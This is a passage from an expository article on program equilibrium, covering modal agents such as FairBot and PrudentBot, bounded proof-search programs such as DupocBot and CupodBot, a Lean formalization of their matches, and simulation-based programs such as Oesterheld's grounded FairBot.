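PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against the four agents in the tables above, which raises the question of whether some modal agent does best against every opponent. Among programs in general, none does, because for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. That opponent recognizes X by comparing program texts. Modal agents can't compare texts, but they have other ways to distinguish between programs.

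TrollBot's formula is □q, so it cooperates with exactly those agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against it. PrudentBot and FairBot get 0, as does any other modal agent that defects against DefectBot and protects itself from exploitation. Arbital's *Modal combat* leaves as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. It does not, because it defects against DefectBot.

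Barasz and colleagues state a general version, which is that if two modal agents X and Y ever play differently against a modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. The chain can be used to build one. Suppose X cooperates with some modal agent W and Y defects against it, and let n be a world by which X's action has settled. An agent that cooperates if PA+n proves "my opponent cooperates with W" will cooperate with X and defect against Y. If X is the one that defects against W, the new agent looks for a proof of defection instead. In both cases, X gets at least 2 from the new agent and Y gets at most 0. Since one can also build an agent that favours Y, neither X nor Y can be at least as good as the other against every modal opponent.

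Such opponents reward or punish an agent for what it does in other matches. WaitFairBot poses a different problem, because it responds only to how the opponent treats it, but responds late. There is one version for each whole number K. Writing □ᴷ for K boxes in a row, its formula is

```
¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ and □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → p)
```

On the chain, WaitFairBot defects at every world from 0 to K, whatever its opponent does. At a higher world, it cooperates if the opponent has cooperated with it at every lower world from K upwards. To get WaitFairBot to cooperate, an opponent must therefore play C at world K, when WaitFairBot has so far only defected.

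Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough. For lack of space, they only sketched the proof in a footnote, but the tables give a short version. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot from world n onwards, and choose K at least as large as n. Up to world K, WaitFairBot defects against X and any third agent that X's formula mentions, just as DefectBot would. X's formula therefore has the same value at world K as it would against DefectBot, so X defects there. That single defection makes WaitFairBot defect at every higher world.

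A stronger proof system helps FairBot against any particular version of WaitFairBot. The table shows two FairBots facing the version with K = 1. One uses PA, and the other uses PA+2 and so ignores worlds 0 and 1.

| World | FairBot with PA | WaitFairBot's reply | FairBot with PA+2 | WaitFairBot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D | C | D |
| 1 | D | D | C | D |
| 2 | D | D | C | C |
| 3 | D | D | C | C |

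The FairBot with PA gets 0 and the one with PA+2 gets 2. But the FairBot with PA+2 loses to a WaitFairBot with a larger K. Each modal agent looks only a limited way up the chain because its formula is fixed, while K can be arbitrarily large.

The same limitation has a worse effect in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* proves that this game has no Nash equilibrium when the players submit modal agents, even if they choose their agents at random. For any finite list of modal agents, there is a world by which all of them have settled, and one can build a modal agent that waits until then and plays the winning reply to each. A player who randomises over infinitely many agents still puts nearly all the probability on some finite list, so the other player can win almost every time. Letting the agents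 themselves toss coins restores an equilibrium.

Barasz and colleagues listed as an open problem whether there is a weaker but useful definition of the best modal agent. A comment on Arbital's *Modal combat* concludes that the evidence now points against one. Its writer had moved on to logical inductors, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes as assigning prices, much like probabilities, to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Another researcher, commenting on *Modal Combat for arbitrary games*, called the modal framework "increasingly deprecated" for the same reason. Neither comment disputes the theorems, but both object that agents that act only on proofs are too restricted a model for a general theory of decisions.

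### What an algorithm can decide

Restricting agents to formulas also makes the outcomes computable. Functional equivalence is undecidable in a general-purpose language, but an algorithm can decide whether a formula is a theorem of GL. If GL proves that two rank-0 agents' formulas are equivalent, the agents play the same way against every modal opponent. Checking for such a proof is therefore a usable test for one kind of equivalence within a class.

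The problem this test solves is PSPACE-complete, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input's length. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Computing a single match is much easier, because no variables remain once both agents are given. According to Arbital, theorems of GL without variables can be recognised in polynomial time, and the tables suggest why, since the number of boxes limits the number of rows. Two of the paper's co-authors, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that computes what any two modal agents do against each other, and the group used it to check the paper's examples.

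A modal agent's formula cannot contain "for every agent" or "there is an agent", because adding such quantifiers to provability logic makes it undecidable. Barasz and colleagues would have liked to study an agent that cooperates if some formal system proves both that its opponent cooperates and that its opponent is unexploitable. This agent is not modal, because unexploitability is a claim about every agent the opponent could face.

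Even for modal agents, the table gives the result of a proof search that is never run. An agent that has to find the proof itself needs a proof budget, and the outcome then depends on how long the proofs are. Duclaux and colleagues have checked matches between such agents in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

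## Programs with a limited proof budget, checked in Lean

A FairBot with a proof budget of k searches only proofs of at most k symbols. There are finitely many of these, so the search always ends, and the program needs no oracle. But some provable statements have no proof short enough for the program to find.

### DupocBot and CupodBot

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, named the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Its mirror image is CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Duclaux and colleagues write the names as DupocBot and CupodBot:

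```
DupocBot(k)(X): if a proof of at most k symbols shows
                   "X cooperates with DupocBot(k)" then return C
                else return D

CupodBot(k)(X): if a proof of at most k symbols shows
                   "X defects against CupodBot(k)" then return D
                else return C
```

The budget can change the result even against DefectBot. If k is 10, CupodBot cooperates and gets −1, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. If k is a billion, which Critch and colleagues put at about 200,000 pages, the proof fits and both programs defect.

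If the proof system is sound, DupocBot is unexploitable at every budget, for the same reason as FairBot. CupodBot never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects. With a large enough budget, two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect, as their unbounded versions do.

The simplest search tries every string of symbols in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in k. That would make DupocBot useless in practice, but the theorems about it depend only on whether a short enough proof exists. Critch and colleagues point out that a DupocBot that tried the proof of mutual cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second against a copy of itself.

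### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

The proof of Löb's theorem repeatedly turns one proof into a longer one, and when the proof budget is limited, the longer proofs must fit within it too. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that several people had told him bounded FairBots would cooperate, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious. The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied proofs of limited length, but his results did not quite apply, because the programs' code refers to the length of proofs about the programs themselves. Critch (2016) proved a bounded version of the theorem that does apply, published in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019).

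Let S be the proof system, let □ₖA mean "A has a proof in S of at most k symbols", and let p[k] be a statement about the number k. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem is:

```
If S proves that □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k above some k₁,
then p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above some k₂
```

The proof follows the original, but uses a second limit g that is much smaller than k, such as a power of the logarithm of k. The self-referring sentence becomes:

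```
L[k] ↔ (if L[k] has a proof of at most g symbols, then p[k])
```

1. Suppose L[k] has a proof of at most g symbols. S can check that proof, and a record of the check is a longer proof that the first one exists.
2. Together, the two proofs yield p[k]. Because g is so much smaller than k, the result fits within k symbols, so □ₖp[k] is true.
3. By the theorem's assumption, p[k] follows.
4. So if L[k] has a proof of at most g symbols, then p[k]. This is what L[k] states, so S has now proved L[k], with a single argument that covers every large k.
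5. Applying the argument to one particular k means writing k out, which takes a number of digits proportional to its logarithm. For large k, the resulting proof of L[k] fits within g symbols.
6. Steps 1 and 2 turn this proof into a proof of p[k] with at most k symbols.

How large k has to be depends mainly on the length of the proof needed for the check in step 1. Critch and colleagues assume that checking a proof of n symbols takes a proof whose length is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16. That is still enough, because k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k, but (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k is about 3 × 10³². The shortest proof may be far shorter than this argument guarantees, and nobody has computed the actual threshold.

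For two DupocBots, let p[k] be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k). DupocBot's code makes □ₖp[k] → p[k] provable, so for large k a proof of p[k] exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. For two CupodBots, let p[k] instead be the statement that CupodBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k). The same argument then shows that both defect.

Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect. They usually reasoned that the proof would have to show that the other program finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on without end, so it could never fit into k symbols. The sentence L[k] avoids this regress by referring to itself instead of containing copies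 of itself.

Critch shows that two DupocBots cooperate even with different budgets, provided both budgets are sufficiently large and each program may search slightly further to allow for the length of its opponent's text. Roughly, DupocBot also cooperates with any other program that always cooperates when its opponent's cooperation is easy to verify. If proving that a program cooperates takes more than k symbols, DupocBot defects against it.

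Critch and colleagues also give a probabilistic version, in which each program searches for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When the proof budget k is large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their draws are independent. For q = 0.9, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

### Programs that prove conditionals

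Van der Hoek and colleagues considered a player who cooperates if and only if "if I cooperate, he cooperates" is true. In their language, this player has no coherent outcome against an opponent who always defects. A program that instead runs a bounded search for a proof of that conditional always chooses an action. Critch and colleagues call this program CIMCIC, for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation". It is unexploitable and defects against DefectBot, and when the proof budget k is large, it cooperates with DupocBot and with copies of itself.

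Its counterpart DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, he defects", and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID with a large enough budget defects against everybody, although its rule seems meant only to guard against exploiters. Critch and colleagues had set its match against CooperateBot as an exercise marked "easy", and their answer, mutual cooperation, is therefore wrong.

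To see why, let P be "DIMCID defects" and Q be "the opponent defects". The conditional that DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to "P or Q". Any proof of P becomes a proof of "P or Q" with one more step, and that proof would make DIMCID defect. So P is true if it has a short enough proof, and by Löb's theorem it has one. This argument holds for any Q, so it doesn't depend on what CooperateBot does.

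Critch had published the right answer years earlier. The same condition defines a program he called IndignationBot, which *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 1* describes as punishing opponents that would be mean to it even if it were nice. In Part 4, he noted that its bounded version defects against CooperateBot "and everyone else, for that matter". Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, which is one reason to have a computer check them.

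### The language and the proof system

In the Lean formalization by Duclaux and colleagues, a program is a term built from ten constructors. Three of these are for programs that receive only partial information about each other. With the other seven, a program can return a fixed action, simulate a match, act on the result of the simulation, or search for a proof. A search has four parts: a budget, a statement to prove, a program to run if the search succeeds, and one to run if it fails. DupocBot is

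```
search  k  "the opponent plays C against me"  (play C)  (play D)
```

The statement can also be that two programs have the same text, or that another statement has a proof within some budget. Such statements can be combined using "not" and "if". The same language therefore supports CliqueBot's comparison, FairBot's proof search and the simulation of opponents.

The proof system S is Peano Arithmetic with two additional constants, one for each action. An extra axiom sets one constant to 0 and the other to 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Critch and colleagues left the proof system unspecified and assumed that it was efficient enough for the bounded theorem. Duclaux and colleagues fixed S, so they could prove what they needed about it. Proving that S can check its own proofs with limited resources takes up 96,000 of the formalization's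 159,000 lines. Language-model agents wrote most of the code over about two months. Readers who trust Lean's checker do not have to trust the agents, but they must read ten definitions to confirm that the theorems are about the intended programs and proofs.

Lean checks proofs of what the programs' searches would find. It does not run the searches themselves, which would take far too long. Some results, such as DupocBot's defection against DefectBot, hold at every budget k and follow from soundness alone. Others, such as the cooperation of two DupocBots, hold for every k above a threshold whose value the proof does not calculate.

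*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, presents another Lean formalization of games between programs with bounded proof search. It covers nine programs and all 45 pairings of them, including each program against a copy of itself. People first wrote a Lean-checked proof of each outcome, and a system of AI agents then proved 40 of the 45 again without help. The system also turns plain-language descriptions of strategies into programs and tries to prove how they play. Lean checks that these proofs are correct for the programs, but not that the programs match the descriptions.

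### Swapping C and D

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. They explain that symmetry is not enough for a proof. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged, but exchanging the letters in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If the proof system encoded C as 0 and D as 1, a statement about cooperation might have a slightly shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defection, so one search could succeed where the other failed.

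Duclaux and colleagues designed S to remove this difference. The axioms are symmetric in the two constants, so swapping the constants throughout a proof gives a proof of the swapped statement, with the same number of symbols.

One difficulty remains. S refers to programs by code numbers, and exchanging the constants in a sentence leaves an ordinary number unchanged. The sentence would go on referring to DupocBot when it should now refer to CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give the two programs a shared number r and name them by how to decode it:

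```
one program:      decode(c_C, c_D, r)
its mirror image: decode(c_D, c_C, r)
```

Exchanging the constants c_C and c_D now turns each name into the other. The outcome follows in four steps:

1. Suppose DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b when they meet.
2. Exchange C and D in both programs. DupocBot becomes CupodBot and CupodBot becomes DupocBot. Each search succeeds or fails as before, because the proofs have the same lengths, so each player's action is reversed. CupodBot, now in DupocBot's place, plays the opposite of a.
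3. This is still a match between DupocBot and CupodBot, with the players listed in the other order, so CupodBot must play b. Therefore b is the opposite of a.
4. Exactly one of them cooperates. It cannot be DupocBot, which never cooperates with a defector.

At every budget, DupocBot therefore defects and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. This means that both searches always fail, even though DupocBot is trying to prove that CupodBot cooperates, CupodBot is trying to prove that DupocBot defects, and both statements are true.

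Without budgets, the chain of worlds gives the same result. DupocBot's formula is □p and CupodBot's is ¬□¬p. At world 0 every box is true, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. That makes both boxes false at every later world, where DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The bounded match was difficult only because of the lengths of proofs, and the solution compares those lengths without calculating any. It settles the conjecture only for S, not for every proof system that Critch and colleagues had in mind.

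### Proving that a search fails

CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except CupodBot, which it recognises by its text:

```
CupodTrollBot(k)(X): if a proof of at most k symbols shows
                        "X is CupodBot(k)" then return D
                     else return C
```

When CupodTrollBot faces DupocBot, it searches for a proof of a false statement. S is sound, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates, whatever k is. DupocBot will also cooperate if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. This requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails, meaning that no proof of the false statement exists with at most k symbols. S can prove this by checking every candidate proof, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with k, so the resulting proof would be far too long. It is unknown whether a short enough proof exists.

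A program that defeats its own search shows that proofs of failure do not always fit within the budget of the search that failed. Duclaux and colleagues call it AntiBot:

```
AntiBot(k)(X): if a proof of at most k symbols shows
                  "AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)" then return C
               else return D
```

If S could prove within k symbols that AntiBot defects against its copy, AntiBot would find the proof and cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So no such proof exists, the search fails, and AntiBot defects, which makes the unproved statement true. Now suppose that whenever a search with budget k fails, S can prove within k symbols what the program does as a result. Then S could prove within k symbols that AntiBot defects. No such proof exists, so the supposition is false.

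AntiBot rules out a general guarantee, but a short proof might still exist for CupodTrollBot. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to a question about consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. S can prove Con(n) for each n, since only finitely many proofs need checking. If DupocBot can find the proof it needs within k symbols, then S can prove Con(n) within about k symbols for some n only slightly smaller than k. It is an open problem whether S can prove Con(n) in so few symbols.

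The known bounds are consistent with either answer. According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols for some positive ε. For one kind of proof system, a later result raised this lower bound to roughly n/(log n)², which is still below n. Pudlák proved in 1986 that a polynomial number of symbols in n is always enough, and *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes this result as covering a large class of natural theories.

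If the upper bound carries over to the way S counts symbols, a DupocBot whose budget is a suitable power of k could prove that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates, and would cooperate too. Both would get 2. If DupocBot cannot find the proof, it defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1. The bigger budget would therefore lower DupocBot's payoff by 1.

In the corresponding match without budgets, FairBot defects because Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that the other program's search fails. PrudentBot solved the same problem by using PA+1, but Duclaux and colleagues observe that a bounded program's only option is a larger budget.

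They also show that a bounded version of PrudentBot exists, answering a question from Critch and colleagues. With the same budget for both tests, it defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot, as it should. Whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with its own copies, depends on whether proofs of failed searches fit within the budget. If the proofs don't fit, both players defect and get 0.

### Outcomes and equilibria for eight programs

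Duclaux and colleagues analyse twelve programs, which can meet in 78 ways. They determine 69 of the outcomes, and prove for each of the other nine what happens if the required proof fits and what happens if it doesn't. Most of their analysis of equilibria concerns eight of the programs. CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot are four of these, and the rest simulate the opponent against other programs:

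- TitForTatBot cooperates if and only if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.
- DBot defects if and only if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates if and only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors the opponent's action.

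The table gives the row program's payoff against each column program, for all sufficiently large k. A payoff of 2 means both programs cooperate, 0 means both defect, 3 means only the column program cooperates, and −1 means only the row program cooperates.

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
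| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1* | 2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1* | 2 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3* | 0 | 3* | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The asterisks mark two undecided matches, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot. Both opponents cooperate with DupocBot because it defects against DefectBot. To prove that they cooperate, DupocBot has to prove that its own search against DefectBot fails. The table assumes that this proof exceeds the budget. If it fits, both players cooperate in these matches.

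If players may choose their programs at random, the equilibria form three groups. Within a group, each player can use any of the listed mixtures, or a blend of them, regardless of which the other player uses.

| Chance that both cooperate | Mixtures | Each player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DupocBot alone; CooperateBot 2/3, DupocBot 1/3; TitForTatBot 2/3, DupocBot 1/3; CooperateBot 2/3, TitForTatBot 2/9, DupocBot 1/9 | 2 |
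| 11/18 | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | 3/2 |
| 0 | DefectBot alone; DefectBot 2/3, OBot 1/3 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of them. This bound follows from the payoffs in the first table. Suppose a player submits CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t, and DupocBot the rest of the time. An opponent who switches to DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the other two, or 3c on average. In equilibrium, this can't exceed the 2 the opponent gets from mutual cooperation, so c is at most 2/3. An opponent who switches to OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DupocBot, so 2c + 3t must also be at most 2. Under these two limits, c + t is at most 8/9, reached when c is 2/3 and t is 2/9, so the probability of DupocBot is at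 least 1/9.

DupocBot is indispensable for a fully cooperative equilibrium in the eight-program game only because no other program on the list both cooperates with itself and cannot be exploited. CIMCIC, one of the four programs left out, also has both properties, so two CIMCICs are a fully cooperative equilibrium. Two CliqueBots would be another.

The three groups do not show which equilibrium a population would reach. Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations, each starting with random proportions of the eight programs. A program's share grew when it earned more than the average. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived in 955 of them, because each earns 2 against the others and so none has an advantage.

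Adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. DupocTrollBot defects against DupocBot's exact text and cooperates with every other program. DefectBot scores 3 against it and DupocBot scores 0, which can make DupocBot so rare that it seldom meets a program that will cooperate with it. The assumed outcomes of the undecided matches have a similarly small effect. If we instead assume in the eight-program table that DupocBot finds its proofs about DBot and EBot, two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, and 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation.

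## Programs that run their opponent

A program can avoid searching for proofs about its opponent by running the opponent's code and looking at the result. The simplest version, which we can call CopyBot, runs the opponent against itself and copies the opponent's action:

```
CopyBot(X): return X(CopyBot)
```

CopyBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. Against another CopyBot it never returns an action, because the first copy runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. The pair therefore has no outcome on a real computer, unlike two Copy-Now programs in the decision-tree language, which had two coherent outcomes.

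### The e-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the regress by adding one line. His program, the e-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability e and otherwise behaves like CopyBot:

```
GroundedFairBot(X): with probability e, return C
                    otherwise, return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each run either returns C at once, with probability e, or starts another run. The probability that the chain goes on for more than n runs is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run returns C, the run that started it copies this, and so on back to the first. Both players therefore cooperate, and only the number of runs is random.

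If N is the average number of runs in a chain, then N = 1 + (1 − e)N, because the first run always happens and another chain follows with probability 1 − e. So N = 1/e. With e = 0.01, the program takes 100 runs on average, 99 of them simulations. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld agrees that this is wasteful when e is small. He suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and return C without running the chain.

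Long chains can also prevent cooperation. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which copies its opponent's simulated action but defects if the simulation takes more than a second. If e is very small, BudgetBot will usually run out of time against the grounded FairBot and defect.

The two programs don't need the same text or even the same e. One of them can be CopyBot (the case e = 0), because the chain still ends as long as the other program's e is positive.

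### The equilibrium check

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p against the grounded FairBot. The grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability e and otherwise copies a simulated action, which is C with probability p. It therefore cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p. In this prisoner's dilemma, the other player's cooperation is worth 3 and one's own costs 1, so the opponent's average payoff is

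```
3(e + (1 − e)p) − p = 3e + p(2 − 3e)
```

If e is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with p, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. With e = 0.01, for example, an opponent that cooperates half the time earns only 1.015. If e is exactly 2/3, every p earns 2. Two grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium for any e up to and including 2/3.

The grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. It loses e on average in that match, and DefectBot gains 3e. A smaller e reduces the loss but lengthens the chains. The loss is 0.1 with an average of 10 runs, or 0.01 with an average of 100.

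Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. Cooperating outright corresponds to tit-for-tat's first move, and simulating the opponent corresponds to looking at the opponent's last move. Like the program, tit-for-tat loses a little to a player who always defects, because it cooperates on the first move. Oesterheld also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies. The method requires that a strategy react only to the opponent's last move, which excludes Grim Trigger.

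### What one simulation reveals

When the grounded FairBot runs its opponent, it gets the opponent's output on only one input, the grounded FairBot's own text. If the opponent randomises, that output is only one sample. This falls far short of establishing functional equivalence, but it is enough here because the players' payoffs depend only on what the two programs do in this match.

A program that simulates its opponent can be exploited if it runs the opponent against a program other than itself. The forum post considers a program that simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does, because a program that doesn't exploit CooperateBot is probably safe to trust. But an opponent that cooperates only with programs that ignore their input passes this test, then defects in the real match and gets 3. JustBot had the same weakness, because it also checked how its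 opponent treated a different program.

One action doesn't show whether the opponent would have retaliated against a defection, so the grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 instead of 3. In the interview, Oesterheld gives a reason this may be sensible when the opponent's author understands program games. Suppose she draws her program at random from a list. The first program is CooperateBot, the second cooperates if you cooperate with the first, the third cooperates if you cooperate with the second, and so on. Let the first have probability e, the second e(1 − e), the third e(1 − e)², and so on. If you defect only against CooperateBot, you gain 1 with probability e but lose 3 with probability e(1 − e), when you face the second program. On average, you lose more than you gain whenever e is below 2/3, the same threshold as before. Oesterheld still thinks that exploiting CooperateBots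 is usually worthwhile in real tournaments, where many entries are badly written.

### Matches against programs that search for proofs

Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses Löb's theorem to prove that FairBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate. Let A be "FairBot cooperates with the grounded FairBot" and B be "the grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever its random draw". The proof takes four steps:

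```
1. □B → A     from FairBot's code
2. A → B      from the grounded FairBot's code
3. □B → B     from 1 and 2
4. B          by Löb's theorem
```

Line 2 holds because the grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action. FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates, so the grounded FairBot cooperates too.

CIMCIC looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent cooperates. Against the grounded FairBot, this conditional is line 2 with CIMCIC in FairBot's place. It follows directly from the grounded FairBot's code, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

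PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, but the grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − e. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot to require that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − e, PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and gets 3e on average, while the grounded FairBot gets −e.

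Simulation has an advantage when an opponent is hard to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network. Proving anything about its output may be impossible, but another program can still run it.

### Simulating several players

With three players, a natural program would simulate both of the others. But if each run starts two more with probability 1 − e, the runs multiply faster than they end whenever e is below 1/2. The probability h that they all eventually stop satisfies h = e + (1 − e)h², and is the smaller solution, e/(1 − e). With e = 0.1, the program has a one in nine chance of returning an action.

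Simulating one opponent at random avoids this, and it is enough in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where defecting hurts everyone else. It fails when the players need to punish a specific player. If a program simulates player 2 and she defects, the result doesn't show whether she defected first or was punishing player 3 for defecting in a simulation she ran.

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by making all the simulations stop together. They treat a program's random draws as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that it receives at the start. Suppose e is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The program then works as follows:

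1. It counts the numbers before the first one below e. Here there are two, so it will simulate two earlier rounds.
2. It runs every player's program, including its own, on the list that starts at 0.04. Since 0.04 is below e, they all act at once, without simulating anyone.
3. It runs them all again on the list that starts at 0.35. This time, each program works out what everyone did in step 2 and reacts to it.
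4. It now has a record of two rounds, and chooses its own action in response.

The programs are in effect simulating a repeated game. Since they have the whole history, not just the last move, they can use Grim Trigger. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but most runs are duplicates, so a program that stores its results needs only one run per player for each round.

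### With shared random numbers

If all the players' programs receive the same list, they all simulate the same repeated game, and the list determines which round is the real one. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. With a small enough e, the programs can support any payoffs that the players could produce using a shared random draw, as long as each player gets more than her threat value.

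Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, this one covers the case of the two people who disagree about where to meet, because they can now follow the same coin toss. A program that also has private random numbers could use them to hide a defection from the simulations, so the equilibrium programs punish any program that uses its private numbers when doing so would matter.

The players must agree on the source of the numbers and on e. In the interview, Oesterheld describes this as a drawback that the original two-player program did not have. If the players choose slightly different values of e, the programs still stop, but they are no longer playing the same repeated game.

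Players without an outside source can create one by each putting a random string of bits in her program. The programs combine the strings so that the result is random if at least one of them is, and use it to generate the list. But a finite string limits the number of rounds. A program that could detect that it was in the last possible round could safely defect, because no other program would be simulating it.

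### Without shared random numbers

When each program has only its own list, it passes that list to the programs it simulates. The programs then simulate different games, and one may punish a defection that never occurred in another's simulation.

This does no harm in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Each player's action changes the payoffs by the same amounts whatever the other does, so a player's average payoff depends only on how often each of them cooperates, not on whether they cooperate at the same time. For all games in which payoffs add up in this way, Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can support any payoffs that the players could produce with separate draws and that are above the threat values.

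In other games, the timing matters. Suppose player 1 has $3, which she can keep or send to player 2. If she sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns $4. Player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If player 2's program returns $4 with probability p, player 2 earns p(6 − 4p) dollars on average. This is $2 if the program always returns $4, but $2.25 if it does so three quarters of the time.

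Player 1 can prevent this by running two independent simulations and sending the money only if player 2 is fair in both. Player 2 then earns p²(6 − 4p), which is highest at p = 1. The extra simulation causes no regress because player 2's program can be fair without simulating anyone.

More simulations do not always help. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who share 30 gold pieces, 10 each if all cooperate. A single pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split of 9 each, whatever the third does. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, so the other two have to respond together. Defecting in retaliation does not work, because pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting even if the other two also defect.

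Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using random numbers that make him act the same way throughout any one simulated game. Each of the others then detects a defection with a probability of at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 does in the real game. Even at that rate, they both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than the 10 he gets by cooperating.

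Cooper and colleagues prove that no other simulation-based programs can secure 10 each either, as long as they use their opponents' code only by running it and do not punish by running forever. Each program's random numbers determine how deep it simulates, and it can detect a defection only if it simulates deeper than the minimum depth at which the defector defects. Let t be the largest number such that pirate 1 reaches depth t or more with probability at least 3/4, and suppose he defects whenever he reaches depth t or more. He gains 4 if either of the others fails to hire a lawyer and loses only 1 if he is punished. Even if pirate 3 always detects him, deterring him requires pirate 2 to reach depth t + 1 or more with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could then defect at those depths, and deterring her requires pirate 1 to reach depth t + 2 or more with probability at least 3/4, which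 contradicts the choice of t.

Tennenholtz's programs can secure 10 each without shared random numbers, because two programs that compare a third program's text with their own always get the same answer. If pirate 1 submits a different text, the other two always detect it and hire lawyers together. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can support in general without shared random numbers.

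## Programs that are similar but not equivalent

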